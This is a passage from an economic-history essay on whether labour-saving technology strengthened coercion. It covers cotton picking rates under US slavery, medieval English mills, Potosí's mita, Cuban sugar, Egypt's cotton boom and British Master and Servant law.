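Pickers became faster, which gins cannot explain. Olmstead and Rhode's 2008 study measured the increase using account books in which planters and overseers recorded what each person picked. The records cover 142 plantations and 509 crop years between 1801 and 1862, with 704,800 daily entries for about 6,200 people. Olmstead and Rhode averaged the entries for each plantation and year and fitted a trend line, which showed average daily picking rising from 28.1 to 114.2 pounds, about fourfold. After they adjusted for the size and sex of the workforce, the time of year and the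 region, the increase was a little over threefold.

The records are uneven. Only 31 of the crop years fall before 1820, compared with 214 in the 1850s, and Mississippi supplies 200 of them. But when Olmstead and Rhode compare each plantation only with itself in other years, picking rates still rise by nearly 1.9 percent a year. Almost every plantation in the 1850s had a higher picking rate than the median plantation before 1820.

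Olmstead and Rhode considered several explanations for the rise in picking rates. Economists had credited the efficiency of large plantations to gang labor, in which groups of slaves worked at a forced common pace, but people picked cotton individually. Larger picking crews seemed faster, but the advantage disappeared when Olmstead and Rhode compared crews of different sizes on the same plantation. Better land explains part of the increase. Rates rose to about 125 pounds a day in the newer states by 1862, but they also more than doubled in the older states, from about 39 pounds in 1811 to 84.

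Olmstead and Rhode attribute most of the increase to new seed. In 1806 Walter Burling brought cotton seed from Mexico City to Natchez, Mississippi, where planters crossed it with local varieties. The new plants had large bolls (the pods that hold the cotton) that opened wide, so the fiber hung out and came away easily. They also yielded more lint per pound picked. One of these hybrids, Petit Gulf, spread widely in the 1830s. Twenty-seven workers near Huntsville, Alabama, picked 8,921 pounds of Mexican cotton in two days in 1826, an amount unusual enough that newspapers reported it.

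The best evidence for the seed explanation comes from comparisons within a single plantation. On the Stirling plantation in Louisiana in 1847, 58 people picked a variety called Mastodon on four days and other cotton on the remaining 82. They picked 32 percent more on the Mastodon days, after adjustment for the date. Four days is a small sample, but the owner, the overseer and the threat of punishment were presumably the same all season.

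Olmstead and Rhode's main regressions leave out seed variety because many account books do not mention it. They infer its importance from comparisons like this one, from what planters wrote and from the weakness of the other explanations. This is reasonable, but their claim that seed explains "most of the increase" is a judgment, since they did not measure its share directly.

### The dispute over torture

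The historian Edward Baptist attributes the same fourfold increase to violence. In *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014), according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's summary, he argues that planters set each person a daily quota, whipped anyone who missed it and kept raising the quota, so enslaved people learned to pick faster to avoid the whip. Baptist wrote that enslavers "used measurement to calibrate torture", in a passage reprinted in Civil War Memory's *What Historians Missed about the Baptist Kerfuffle* (2014).

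Baptist relies heavily on the narratives of people who survived slavery. In comments on *Continuing the Debate on Slavery and Capitalism* (2015), a post on the history blog The Junto, he argued that the narratives describe a new system that planters adopted around 1800. He also thought the account books supported him, because he saw no clear reason for planters to weigh every basket if better seed explained the rise in picking rates. He added that his book does discuss new breeds of cotton. In a longer reply on The Junto, *Correcting an Incorrect “Corrective”* (2015), he defended the argument against the sociologist John Clegg, who had drawn on Olmstead and Rhode.

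Scholars in this dispute agree that enslaved pickers were whipped, but disagree about whether violence made pickers faster decade after decade. Olmstead and Rhode quote a Mississippi doctor who described the evening routine in the 1830s. The overseer went down the list of weights on his slate, called up those who had brought in less than usual and, if he did not accept their reasons, gave them ten, twenty or fifty lashes. An Alabama planter wrote in 1834 that he would make the women on his plantation pick at least 100 pounds or whip them "like the devil".

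Picking speed barely changed in Sea Island cotton, where planters had no comparable new varieties. If planters had simply become better at forcing people to work, picking should have sped up there too. This is a good argument against Baptist, but not a decisive one, because the Sea Island sample has only 12 plantations, and at least some planters in coastal South Carolina set a fixed daily task, so they may never have used the rising quotas he describes.

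Pseudoerasmus, a pseudonymous blogger on economic history, argues against Baptist in *Baptism by Blood Cotton* (2014). He points out that Caribbean sugar planters drove gangs harshly for a long time before 1800 with little or no growth in output per worker. He adds that picking rates varied widely between plantations in the 1850s, which would be odd if planters everywhere had adopted the same scientific system of torture. According to an article on the history site Bunk, Olmstead and Rhode later found that daily picking followed the course of the season rather than a quota. In that reply, *Cotton, slavery, and the new history of capitalism* (2018), they accuse Baptist and two other historians of mishandling evidence in ways that affect their main conclusions.

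Baptist's best counterargument concerns farm productivity after the Civil War. *The Baptist Question Redux* (Pseudoerasmus 2015) reports that he cited an estimate that southern farm productivity fell by 40 percent once slavery ended, and said that this destroyed the seed explanation. Freed people still had the improved seed, so the loss of the whip would have to explain the fall.

The plantation records partly support him, since Olmstead and Rhode found that picking rates fell significantly on several plantations right after the war. On the Oakland plantation in Louisiana, however, 20 freed men and women averaged 157 pounds over two days in October 1866. Enslaved people there had averaged 74 pounds in October in the 1810s, when they were picking an older variety. Two days at the height of the season can't represent a year, but they show that freed people could pick twice as fast as their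 enslaved predecessors had.

The postwar fall in output is also compatible with the seed explanation. If violence made people work a third harder than they otherwise would have in both 1801 and 1860, it would explain none of the growth between those years, but output would still drop when the violence stopped. New seed probably explains most of the rise in picking, while force made people work harder and longer throughout the period than they would have chosen.

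The two causes may also have reinforced each other. A plant that lets a worker pick four times as much cotton makes each hour of picking more valuable, and weighing the baskets makes the work easier to check. By the 1850s planters could buy printed account books for recording this work, in three sizes according to how many people they owned. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers use more force when labor is more valuable and when it is easier to check.

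### Was slavery dying before 1793?

The common account that slavery was fading until Whitney revived it is partly true of the North. Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780, and in 1787, the year of Ellsworth's prediction, Congress banned slavery in the territory north of the Ohio River. But Pennsylvania's law is little evidence of whether slavery was profitable in South Carolina.

Most of the evidence from the South suggests that slavery was not dying out before the cotton gin. Kentucky entered the Union in 1792 with slavery intact. At the Constitutional Convention, delegates from South Carolina and Georgia insisted on protecting the import of slaves, and the Constitution barred Congress from ending it before 1808. Planters who expected slavery to die out would have had little reason to fight for that protection. They already grew rice, and from about 1786 they also grew Sea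 Island cotton. The enslaved population rose 28 percent between 1790 and 1800, which does not suggest decline, but the census began only in 1790 and so cannot settle the question.

The claim is more plausible for states such as Virginia and Maryland, where tobacco was a less dependable crop. Delaware grew no cotton, and by 1860 slavery was shrinking there although it was still legal. Something similar might have happened elsewhere in the upper South if cotton planters had not been bidding for enslaved people. The interstate slave trade gave a Virginia owner who did not need another worker a reason to keep that worker enslaved, because a trader would pay a price supported by the profits of cotton land in Mississippi. A series of Virginia slave prices from the 1780s would test the claim much better than politicians' predictions.

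### The gin and the other causes

British inventors had mechanized spinning a few decades before the gin, and the mills' demand for cotton grew so quickly that American output rose more than fiftyfold between 1800 and 1860 while the real price fell by only about a quarter. The market version of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model suggests that such a large world market made the gin more likely to strengthen coercion.

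Planters also needed better seed. A disease called the rot destroyed about half the crop in parts of the lower Mississippi Valley in 1815 and 1816, and planters turned to Mexican cotton partly because it resisted the disease better. M. W. Phillips, a Mississippi planter who bred and sold seed, wrote that the improved varieties could "hardly be regarded as of less importance" than the gin.

The new seed complicates the usual explanation of the gin, that mechanizing one step made people more valuable at another. The seed saved labor on picking, the step where workers were scarce. A planter in 1860 needed roughly a quarter as many days of picking per pound as a planter in 1801, yet he still wanted more pickers. So a technology that saves labor on the coerced work itself can still increase demand for coerced workers, provided that it doesn't replace them entirely, as a mechanical cotton picker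 could have, and that buyers will take the extra output.

The new cotton land came from Native nations. After a war with the Creeks, the United States forced them to give up more than 20 million acres in 1814, mostly in Alabama. The Choctaw, Chickasaw and Cherokee lost most of their remaining southern land in the 1830s, after Congress passed the Indian Removal Act. Without that land, planters would have had to grow their cotton in the older states, where workers produced about half as much.

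Each of these causes made the others more effective, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of slavery's expansion the gin caused. Ginned cotton would have had few buyers without British mills, which in turn would have had to rely on coastal cotton, imports and hand-cleaned lint without the gin. It is harder to say whether planters could have managed with roller gins. Those in the Mississippi Valley grew a smooth-seeded cotton called Creole that suited these machines, at least until the rot struck.

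The gin spread across the whole cotton South, leaving no comparable group of southern planters without it, so its separate effect cannot be measured from this history alone. The case is still a counterexample to the claim that labor-saving machinery always makes slavery unnecessary. It cannot show how often machinery strengthens slavery, and it comes from a country where slavery was already legal, land was cheap and slaveholders helped write the laws. Egypt's nineteenth-century cotton boom offers a better test of cause because it affected some districts more than others.

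### Who stood to lose from emancipation

Allen and colleagues use their model of the American economy in 1860 to estimate what would have happened if slavery had ended without a war. They remove slavery from the model in stages. In 1860 the enslaved received food, clothing and shelter worth about $61 a year. The table gives their gain from the change as the increase in this living that they would have valued equally.

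| What changes in the model | Gain to the enslaved | Change in US output |
|---|---|---|
| Owners can no longer force extra work | 361% | −0.9% |
| Enslaved people also keep what they earn | 731% | +6.5% |
| They also choose their work and home, but only within the South | 889% | −2.9% |
| They can live anywhere in the country | 1,192% | +9.1% |

With complete freedom, national output rises by 9.1 percent. Manufacturing grows by 27 percent and services by 21 percent, while southern farm output falls by 29 percent. The welfare of workers who were already free falls by 0.7 percent, because freed people compete with them for jobs in the more attractive places. Slaveholders lose their entire profit, which Allen and colleagues put at $276 a year for each enslaved person.

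Most of the growth in output depends on freed people moving. In the model, 69 percent of them go to the North, where they produce more. If they have to stay in the South, many still leave the hot, malarial cotton counties for healthier places where they produce less, and national output falls. The model assumes that moving costs nothing and that free and enslaved workers are otherwise identical. Census figures for 1870 suggest that Black southerners moved much less than it predicts, and Allen and colleagues mention racial violence, family ties and new laws restricting Black workers as possible reasons. The 9.1 percent is an estimate of the output lost to slavery, most of which the country did not gain when slavery ended.

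Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, find large gains from emancipation even though output falls in their calculation, because they count the suffering of enslaved people as a cost of production that owners did not pay. An enslaved person cost an owner about $60 a year, including food and the yearly return on the purchase price. After the war, landowners had to offer about two and a half times the usual pay to get people to work in gangs, which puts the cost to the worker at $100 or more. Hornbeck and Logan's much higher estimate of $420 is based on the extra pay people demand for risking their lives. Multiplied by four million people, the gap between $60 and these figures comes to 4 to 35 percent of national output.

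The range is wide because nobody knows how to put a price on being enslaved, but even at the low end, the owner's accounts leave out a large part of the cost. Hornbeck and Logan conclude that a technology such as the gin can make an economy worse off if it expands slavery, because the added cost to enslaved people exceeds the value of the added output. The economist Mark Stelzner and the historian Sven Beckert give slavery a more positive role, arguing in a working paper that it was central to American growth before the Civil War, according to Equitable Growth's *New research shows slavery’s central role in U.S. economic growth*, which notes that the paper is under revision.

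None of these gains gave slaveholders a reason to give up slavery. At $778 each, the 3.95 million people they held in 1860 had a market value of about $3.1 billion, or nearly three-quarters of a year's national output. Abolition without compensation would have wiped out that wealth. Most of the benefit of abolition would have gone to the enslaved, who could not buy their freedom because hardly anyone would lend to them against their future wages. Rising productivity only increased what owners stood to lose, as Domar's point about slave prices implies.

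Free southerners who owned no slaves had less to gain from slavery, and some were harmed by it. Bleakley and Rhode compared counties on either side of the border between free and slave states. On the slave side, farmland was worth about 55 percent less per acre and wages were about 10 percent higher, although the soil and climate were similar. They infer that free people disliked living in a slave society and had to be paid extra to do it. The economic historian Joseph Francis has criticized the study's statistics in print. The border counties also grew little cotton, so the comparison is better evidence of slavery's effect on free settlers than of the profits of planters in Mississippi.

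Bleakley and Rhode argue that slaveholders preserved slavery by controlling southern state governments. Those governments restricted the antislavery press, spent little on schools for ordinary white children and required white men to serve in the patrols that caught runaways. In one Virginia county in 1799, a patroller went out several nights a week for eight to fourteen hours at a time. In the 1850s, a man who owned no slaves complained that after a day's work he had to walk the streets from nine in the evening until three in the morning so that slaveholders could sleep. He said he was thinking of moving to a free state.

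## Mills, silver refining and steam-powered sugar

The cotton gin sped up one step of the work, but enslaved people still did the rest. Water mills in medieval England, mercury refining in colonial Peru and steam engines in Cuba also saved labor in places where owners or rulers already used force. The four cases differ in whose labor the technology saved and how easily people could escape.

### Mills and plows in medieval England

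A household without a mill ground its grain by hand between two stones. Daron Acemoglu, who helped build the coercion model, and Simon Johnson use mills as a central example in *Power and Progress* (2023). They estimate that a small vertical waterwheel, run by five to ten people, did the work of 30 to 60 people grinding by hand. England had about 6,000 water mills at the end of the eleventh century and about twice as many two centuries later. Windmills spread from the 1100s in flat country, where streams ran too slowly to turn a wheel. Heavy wheeled plows pulled by six or eight oxen, better crop rotation and more horses also helped roughly double yields per hectare between 1000 and 1300.

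Peasants still had to plow, sow and harvest, and many owed unpaid days on the lord's land. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that better technology made those days worth more to the lord. In a free labor market he would have hired more people, and wages would have risen. Because he controlled the local court that settled disputes over labor dues, he could instead demand more days from the people he already had. In parts of England, peasants came to spend twice as many hours in the lord's fields as they had before the Norman Conquest of 1066.

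Lords and monasteries owned many of the mills. The church alone held an estimated 43 percent of England's powered mills in the fourteenth century (Braddick and Winter, *Mill litigation in the equity side of the Exchequer c.1558 to 1815*). A custom called suit of mill protected owners from competition. It obliged the people of a manor to grind their grain at the lord's mill and leave part of it as a toll (Winter 2026, *Economics, politics, and custom at the country mill*). They could go elsewhere only if the mill failed to serve them within a day or two. The custom lasted for centuries. In the 1690s the lord of Bovey Tracey, in Devon, bought a rival's mills, demolished them and put a clause in the lease that forbade anyone to rebuild them.

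The monastery of St Albans spent £100 upgrading its mills in the thirteenth century and then insisted that its tenants use them. Many preferred to process their cloth at home rather than pay the fees. In 1274 the abbot tried to seize cloth from their houses. The tenants went to the king's court, which ruled for the abbot. A more violent dispute followed in 1326 over grain and hand mills. Tenants besieged the monastery twice, but the abbot won, confiscated the household millstones and paved a courtyard with them. During the Peasants' Revolt of 1381, farmers stormed the monastery and broke up the courtyard.

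The abbot was forcing people to pay to use his mill. A tenant with a hand mill would pay no more for grinding than the time it saved her was worth, so her hand mill limited the toll he could charge. Once he had taken her stones, he could charge more than that. The abbot's mill could therefore leave her worse off than if nobody had built it, even if she never worked an extra hour in his fields.

Acemoglu and Johnson estimate that farm output per person rose by about 15 percent between 1100 and 1300, while most peasants ate less. An elite of at most 5 percent of the population took most of the surplus and spent much of it on cathedrals and monasteries.

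The economist Paul Seabright, who reviewed the book for the TLS (2023), rejected its statement that most medieval peasants saw little or no improvement. He pointed out that real wages in western Europe rose substantially after the Black Death, and he attributed their fall more than a century later to population growth rather than a return of feudalism. Acemoglu and Johnson describe the same rise in wages and explain it by a shortage of workers that weakened English lords. Seabright's objection therefore counts against their claim as a description of the whole Middle Ages, but it has little bearing on the two centuries before the plague.

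Population growth is a rival explanation for those two centuries as well. England had about 2.2 million people in 1100 and 5 million in 1300. If output per person rose by 15 percent, total output grew to about 2.6 times its earlier level, mostly because there were more people. More people on the same land usually means lower earnings for each peasant, whatever the lord does. Acemoglu and Johnson reject the argument, dating back to Thomas Malthus, that population growth inevitably absorbs such gains. They point to the cathedrals as evidence of where the surplus went. The cathedrals show that there was a surplus and that the church had a lot of it, but crowding could also have made peasants poorer.

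Historians of milling also disagree about how much the monopoly mattered. In Winter's account of the dispute, Marc Bloch and Pierre Dockès saw suit of mill as a pervasive tool of oppression. Richard Holt thought it bound only unfree tenants. John Langdon found that it bound free tenants too, but that lords enforced it unevenly. Langdon estimated that manorial mills made up 40 percent of the milling sector south of the Humber in the fourteenth century. The rest were tenants' mills, town mills and private horse or hand mills. In southwest England, mills brought in only about 8 percent of a manor's revenue on average. Holt, in *The Medieval Mill*, asks whether the mill had any noticeable effect on medieval production.

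In the village of Walsham-le-Willows, only thirteen people were charged with milling away from the lord's mill between 1316 and 1398, according to *Walsham's Two Medieval Windmills*. They paid twopence to sixpence each, when a day's pay was about threepence. Either nearly everyone obeyed or the lord did not check carefully.

The Norman Conquest makes it harder to tell whether the mills caused heavier labor dues. The Normans tightened lords' control over peasants after 1066, and England already had its 6,000 water mills a few decades later, so labor dues might have become heavier without any new machinery. There is good evidence that some lords used force to keep the profits of their mills, but much less evidence that mills led them to demand more field work.

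The case is even weaker for plows, because a lord could make a whole village use one mill but could hardly make it use one plow. Acemoglu and Johnson list plows among the inventions that did almost nothing for peasants, but they also write that peasants lived better when yields rose on their own land and lords were too weak to take the extra.

### Mercury and the draft at Potosí

During its boom, Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, supplied 90 percent of Spanish Peru's silver. In the first decades after 1545, indigenous workers smelted the ore in small wind furnaces called guairas, which gave them some control over the silver and a chance to earn more money (Gil Montero 2011, *Free and Unfree Labour in the Colonial Andes*). But the furnaces needed rich ore, which was running short by the 1560s.

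Mercury made poorer ore worth mining. Workers at a mill crushed the ore to powder and mixed it with mercury, which combined with the silver. They washed away the rest of the ore, then heated the mixture of silver and mercury to drive off the mercury. This process, called amalgamation, took far less work and fuel than smelting the same silver out of poor ore. Miners still had to dig the ore and bring it to the surface, and with poor ore that meant carrying more rock for each ounce of silver.

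Amalgamation and the forced labor draft arrived almost together. Amalgamation had spread in Mexico from the 1550s, according to *Colonial Spanish America*. The Library of Congress (2022) dates its arrival at Potosí to 1572, when Francisco de Toledo, the viceroy of Peru, met a Spaniard from Mexico who knew the method. Refining mills followed in the mid-1570s. The draft, known as the mita, began in 1573, according to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2018). Toledo adapted it from an Inca system of labor service and applied it to men aged 18 to 50 in sixteen provinces. By 1578 his government required more than 14,000 of them to work in the mines for less than the market wage. Silver output rose from 115,000 marks (about 26 metric tons) in 1572 to 887,000 marks (about 204 metric tons) in 1592.

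Gil Montero reproduces figures from a description of Potosí in 1603, which show where the drafted men worked.

| Task | Drafted workers | Hired contract workers |
|---|---|---|
| In the mines | 4,000 | 600 |
| In the refining mills | 600 | 4,000 |
| Fetching salt | 180 | 1,000 |

The new mills ran mostly on hired labor, while drafted men did the worst work in the mines. Many carried ore up ladders in 45-kilogram sacks, with a quota of 25 sacks a day. Rodrigo de Loaisa, a cleric who lived in Potosí, wrote in 1586 that half the healthy men who went in on a Monday might be crippled when they came out on Sunday.

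Few indigenous miners could afford a refining mill, so Spaniards took over refining, which indigenous smelters had controlled. To encourage investment, Toledo gave the Spaniards drafted workers in return for building the mills and the artificial lakes that supplied the mills with water. The mills made ore carriers more valuable, and were worth building because those carriers were cheap. This resembles Acemoglu and Wolitzky's result that an employer who can use force invests more in equipment that raises a worker's output only on the employer's premises.

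The draft reached villages hundreds of kilometers away. A Spaniard named Alfonso Messia twice saw the workers of Chucuito, near Lake Titicaca, set out for Potosí. About 2,200 men left each year with their wives and children, some 7,000 people in all. The 480-kilometer journey took two months. Messia wrote that only about 2,000 people came back. Some of the others died, and the rest stayed in or near Potosí because they had no animals left for the return journey.

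Gil Montero concludes that the silver boom increased the demand for workers and that Toledo organized the draft in that context. Consistent with this, the Lupaqa, the people of Chucuito, sent 500 workers to Potosí in 1567, before the mercury process arrived, and 2,000 in 1578. But Toledo had other reasons for a draft. By the late 1560s the Crown was already pressing for more silver and as much forced labor as its viceroys could organize, and the indigenous population was shrinking, which made workers harder to find. Toledo might have drafted miners even without mercury, though probably fewer, because there would have been much less ore worth carrying.

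The number of forced workers is uncertain. The 1603 description counts 58,800 indigenous workers in Potosí, of whom 5,100 were drafted, 10,500 worked under contract and 43,200 were free wage earners. Lawyers, Guns & Money puts the Crown's demand at 12,000 drafted men at any one time. Part of the gap may exist because many drafted men worked for wages during the weeks they were supposed to rest, and could have been counted as free. Even the free workers had limited freedom, since indigenous men owed tribute and many needed silver to pay it.

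Historians also disagree about how much the draft depended on force alone. Tristan Platt calls it "voluntary unfree labour", because indigenous authorities could negotiate and their communities received benefits in return. Gil Montero replies that this view draws on a later period, when the draft worked differently from Toledo's.

Mercury refining did not depend on drafted labor everywhere. San Antonio del Nuevo Mundo, a silver mine 4,500 meters above sea level, had refining mills and mercury traders but no mita. More than 2,000 indigenous people worked there in 1683, and many had come from districts that owed workers to Potosí. They still needed silver for tribute, and some used it to pay off their mita obligation.

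Forced labor at Potosí also became relatively more important as the mine declined. Drafted men made up about a tenth of the workforce in the early seventeenth century but nearly half by the end of the colonial period, although their number had fallen. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's basic model, in which coercion rises with productivity, does not predict this. A likely explanation is that owners of poor mines, unlike owners of rich ones, could not pay market wages and so depended more on the cheap workers the state supplied.

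### Steam engines and railways in Cuba

British opponents of slavery hoped that steam would help to end it. In 1789 Samuel Whitbread asked the engine makers Boulton & Watt about steam power for the West Indies, after an inquiry from the abolitionist William Wilberforce. But as *Steam and Sugar* points out, sugar mills employed only a small share of a plantation's enslaved workers. A mill that ran on animal power generally needed five workers. Steam could drive the rollers that crushed the cane, but it did not replace the workers who planted and cut it.

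Cut cane spoils within days, so a mill can use only as much as field workers bring to it in time. A planter who bought a faster mill needed more cane and, unless he could buy it from somebody else, more people to cut it. Railways made it profitable to grow sugar on fresh land farther from the ports. Cuba's first line opened in 1837, eleven years before mainland Spain's. In 1868 the island produced about 720,000 metric tons of sugar, over two-fifths of all the cane sugar on the world market, according to the historian Rebecca Scott in *Explaining Abolition* (1984).

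Cuban planters owned both the sugar mills and the enslaved people who worked the fields. They brought in foreign engineers to install and run the steam machinery, and bought the contracts of Chinese laborers, who worked alongside the enslaved workers. Slavery lasted in Cuba until 1886, longer than anywhere else in the Americas except Brazil.

Manuel Moreno Fraginals thought that the machinery had undermined slavery. In *El ingenio*, his study of the sugar mill, he argued that slave labor was incompatible with advanced technology. The American Historical Association's *Manuel Moreno Fraginals* (2001) describes him as Cuba's best-known historian from the early 1960s. Fenoaltea's distinction between effort and care suggests a possible reason for the incompatibility, since fear can keep a man cutting cane but is a poor way to make him look after a steam engine. The timing also seems to support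 Moreno, since abolition in Cuba began just as the industry reached its technical height.

Moreno's evidence included the modern mill of Las Cañas, where Chinese contract laborers worked. Scott doubts that these workers were meaningfully free, because employers used much the same force on them as on slaves. If planters thought the Chinese were better with machines, she suggests, this may have been partly because they expected so little of slaves. Any real difference could have come from the workers' background or from the prospect of freedom when their contracts ended. On this reading, planters at Las Cañas combined new machinery with a second kind of forced labor.

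The planters' politics are also hard to reconcile with Moreno's view. Francisco Feliciano Ibáñez, a major planter who promoted large central mills, was a conservative on abolition. If machinery had made slaves a burden, planters like him should have been glad to free them. Moreno read the planters' policy of "good treatment", which aimed to let the enslaved population reproduce itself, as the clearest symptom that slavery was dissolving. Scott answers that concessions such as bonuses and garden plots could in some cases strengthen slavery.

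The historian Laird Bergad, who worked on plantation records and slave prices, found that slave labor remained profitable into the 1870s. Dale Tomich treats Cuban sugar, American cotton and Brazilian coffee as parts of a "second slavery". He describes them as new plantation economies tied to early capitalism and the world market, according to a summary in The Nation (2024). Robin Blackburn considers the second slavery more durable and more productive than colonial slavery, in a passage in Jacobin's *Slavery, Capitalism, and the Politics of Abolition* (2024).

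In *Slave emancipation in Cuba* (2000), Scott attributes the end of Cuban slavery to a long conflict in which enslaved people played a large part. They fled, joined the rebellion against Spain, went to court and bought their freedom. These options were easier to use in some places than in others. Officials recorded 3,359 cases between 1873 and 1877 in which an enslaved person began to buy freedom at a fixed price, and 1,413 of those cases were in the city of Havana, far from most of the cane.

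Abolition also influenced the machinery. *El progreso del azúcar es el progreso de Cuba* (Santamaría García, 2014) finds that international competition drove the major reorganization of Cuban mills in the late nineteenth century, but that the end of slavery helped determine how it happened. Some of the link between modern mills and free labor may therefore reflect the effect of emancipation on technology.

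The strict version of Moreno's thesis looks wrong, since planters ran advanced mills with forced labor for decades and fought to keep it. A weaker version is still plausible. Modern mills created some jobs for which planters preferred other workers, which may have helped them adapt as slavery ended.

### Who owned the machine and who could leave

| | Work the technology saved | Work left to coerced people | Main owners | Ways out |
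|---|---|---|---|---|
| English mills | Grinding at home | Field work for the lord | Lords and monasteries | Hand mills, rival mills, towns |
| Potosí | Extracting silver from poor ore | Carrying ore | Spanish mill owners | Payment in silver, migration |
| Cuba | Crushing and transporting cane | Growing and cutting cane | Planters | Flight, rebellion, self-purchase |

Like the cotton gin, amalgamation and steam power complemented coerced labor because each could process more raw material than the existing workers supplied. The English mill replaced work that peasants did for themselves, and a lord could profit from it through tolls without demanding more labor. The evidence that the mill also complemented peasants' work in the lord's fields is the weakest that Acemoglu and Johnson offer.

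Ownership mattered most in England and Potosí, where ordinary people had owned or controlled the older equipment, and less in Cuba, where enslaved people had no such independence. A household or a small group of workers could afford a hand mill or a guaira but not a water-powered mill, so the new technique also shifted control to people with capital and influence over the courts or the viceroy.

How long coercion lasted depended more on whether people could leave than on the machinery. Suit of mill cases declined after the Black Death, as Braddick and Winter note, partly because tenants had more power to demand freedoms from their lords, although the number of mills also fell for lack of business. The mines and mills at Potosí kept using drafted labor until the mita ended with independence in 1825. Cuban planters lost their slaves while their mills were becoming more advanced.

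These cases are well known partly because machinery and force grew together in them, so they are a biased sample. San Antonio used mercury without a labor draft. Planters in the British Caribbean also bought steam engines, but Parliament abolished slavery there in 1833. Reviews of *Power and Progress* raise a related problem. Caprettini (2023), in a mostly favorable review, wanted more examples of technological paths that societies did not take. The Cato Institute's hostile review objects that the book uses economic history without testing it. A fair test would include all the places that adopted a technology, even those where forced labor shrank or stayed the same.

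## Natural experiments with booms and labor shortages

Mills, mercury and steam engines spread alongside conquests, new laws and new markets, so it is hard to tell how much forced labor each technology caused. For a cleaner test, economists often study a jump in the price of something forced workers produce. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the employer cares about price multiplied by output, so a higher price gives him the same reason to use force as a better tool does. If the price of a basket in the laundry rises from $10 to $16, the work of ten people washing and ironing by hand is worth $80 an hour, the same as after the owner bought the washing machine.

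A price boom makes forced work more valuable without reducing the number of workers needed. With the washing machine, five ironers could do the work that used to take ten people, so the owner would have no use for the other five unless customers brought more laundry. After a price rise, he still needs all ten. Price booms can therefore test whether owners use more force when forced work becomes more valuable, but not what happens to people whom a machine replaces.

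### Egypt's cotton boom

American cotton supplies collapsed during the Civil War, and Egypt quadrupled its cotton production and exports by 1865. Saleh (2024), in *Trade, Slavery, and State Coercion of Labor*, found that the boom increased slavery and forced labor in Egypt, although the North American Review had written in 1864 that the barbarism of the South was "working out the regeneration of Egypt". Egypt was too small a producer to set the world price, so its landholders had not caused the boom.

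Egyptian landholders had access to two kinds of forced labor. Anyone with enough money could buy slaves, most of them black Africans whom raiders had captured in Sudan. Only the Ottoman-Egyptian elite, who owned the large estates and controlled the soldiers, could force local villagers to work. On the most common kind of large estate in 1848, peasants who owed taxes worked for the landlord without pay until they cleared the debt. Slaves made up about 1 percent of the population at the time, and few worked in the fields. About 7 percent of rural people lived on large estates.

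Saleh digitized samples of about 80,000 people from each of the 1848 and 1868 censuses, which list the slaves in every household. He estimates that the number of slaves in rural Egypt rose from 39,762 to 144,592, or from 1 to 3 percent of the rural population. If the cotton boom caused the increase, slavery should have grown faster where cotton grew well, so he compared 25 districts that appear in both censuses. The table shows how much more each outcome changed in a district with high cotton yields than in one with none.

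| Outcome | Extra change in high-cotton districts, 1848–1868 |
|---|---|
| Slaves per household (0.05 in 1848) | +0.19 |
| Free households that owned slaves (1 percent in 1848) | +7 percentage points |
| Slaves per village headman's household | +3 |
| Household heads who were landless farm laborers | −13 percentage points |
| Local people on each large estate | +61 |

The main buyers of slaves were village headmen, who had medium-sized farms but no soldiers. Most of the additional slaves in cotton districts were males of working age, while three-quarters of slaves in the cities were female and probably worked as servants. The headmen therefore seem to have bought field workers rather than spent their cotton profits on domestic help. Slaveholding on the large estates did not rise, presumably because their owners could take villagers instead.

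The elite took villagers, which left the headmen fewer laborers to hire. The average daily wage of a farm laborer rose from 0.72 piasters in 1840–1841 to 1.85 in 1873. Headmen in cotton districts that had more state coercion in 1848 bought more slaves during the boom than headmen in other cotton districts. Coercion in Egypt seems to have spread because the elite made free labor scarce, whereas in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's market model it spreads by worsening workers' outside options.

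The evidence on slavery is stronger than the evidence on state coercion. The censuses record slaves directly, but Saleh measures state coercion by the number of people on large estates, some of whom were tenants or paid workers. The share of rural Egyptians living on such estates also fell from 7 percent in 1848 to 3 percent in 1868, after the boom, although the estates in cotton districts had grown.

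Saleh argues that the remaining estates were harsher. In 1848, 86 percent of estate residents lived on tax-debt estates, which went back to the peasants once they had paid their debt. By 1868, 73 percent lived on permanently confiscated estates belonging to the ruler, Khedive Ismail. The boom also increased the number of soldiers and guards on large estates in cotton districts. This evidence supports the claim that force became more intense, but probably not that more people worked under it nationwide.

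Other events in the twenty years between the censuses may also have affected slavery. Grain prices rose during the Crimean War, and the government drafted villagers to dig the Suez Canal. Saleh adjusts for both, but without an earlier census he can't tell whether slavery was already growing faster in cotton districts. He tries to fill the gap by using slaves' ages to estimate when their owners bought them, which gives only rough support. Travelers and consuls estimated that traders brought in about 5,000 slaves a year after 1845 and 27,500 a year during the boom. These estimates are unreliable, but they also place the increase during the boom.

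### After Egypt abolished slavery

Egypt agreed to abolish slavery in 1877 under British pressure. Saleh expected the elite to replace their freed slaves by forcing more villagers to work, which would have left even fewer people working for wages. Wages did rise, although he has figures for only a few provinces. He found no statistically significant change in state coercion or in the share of people who worked for wages.

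He suggests that politics held the elite back. Village headmen dominated the Egyptian parliament, and once they could no longer buy slaves, they had to compete with the elite for the same villagers. After 1877, members from cotton districts made longer speeches against state coercion than members from other districts. The difference is only weakly significant, and speeches may not have changed what the elite did. Many other things could also have affected the estates, since Egypt had defaulted on its debts in 1876 and Britain occupied the country in 1882.

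State coercion continued until at least the First World War. If Saleh is right, the headmen had tolerated it more easily while they owned slaves, so abolishing slavery may have led them to oppose state coercion without giving them enough power to end it.

The freed people mostly disappear from the records. The Sudanese population of rural Egypt fell from 149,312 in 1882 to 24,766 in 1917. Some may have returned to Sudan, and some of their descendants may have described themselves as Egyptian, but Saleh thinks the most likely explanation is that many of the men died without children.

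### British mills and Puerto Rican coffee

British industrial workers in the nineteenth century could choose their employer, but breaking a contract was a crime until 1875. Under Master and Servant law, a worker who left early for a better job could go to prison. According to the web appendix to Naidu and Yuchtman's study of the law, Parliament first aimed such rules mainly at farm workers and extended the criminal penalties as new industries grew. Mill owners in the country with the most advanced textile machinery of the time therefore also gained a new means of coercion.

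Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive contract enforcement*, tested whether employers used this law more when labor became more valuable. They used changes in the prices of different industries' products, which affected some districts more than others. When demand rose in textiles, iron and coal, prosecutions rose too. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages increased more in counties where prosecutions had been more common, and wages there also responded more strongly to later booms.

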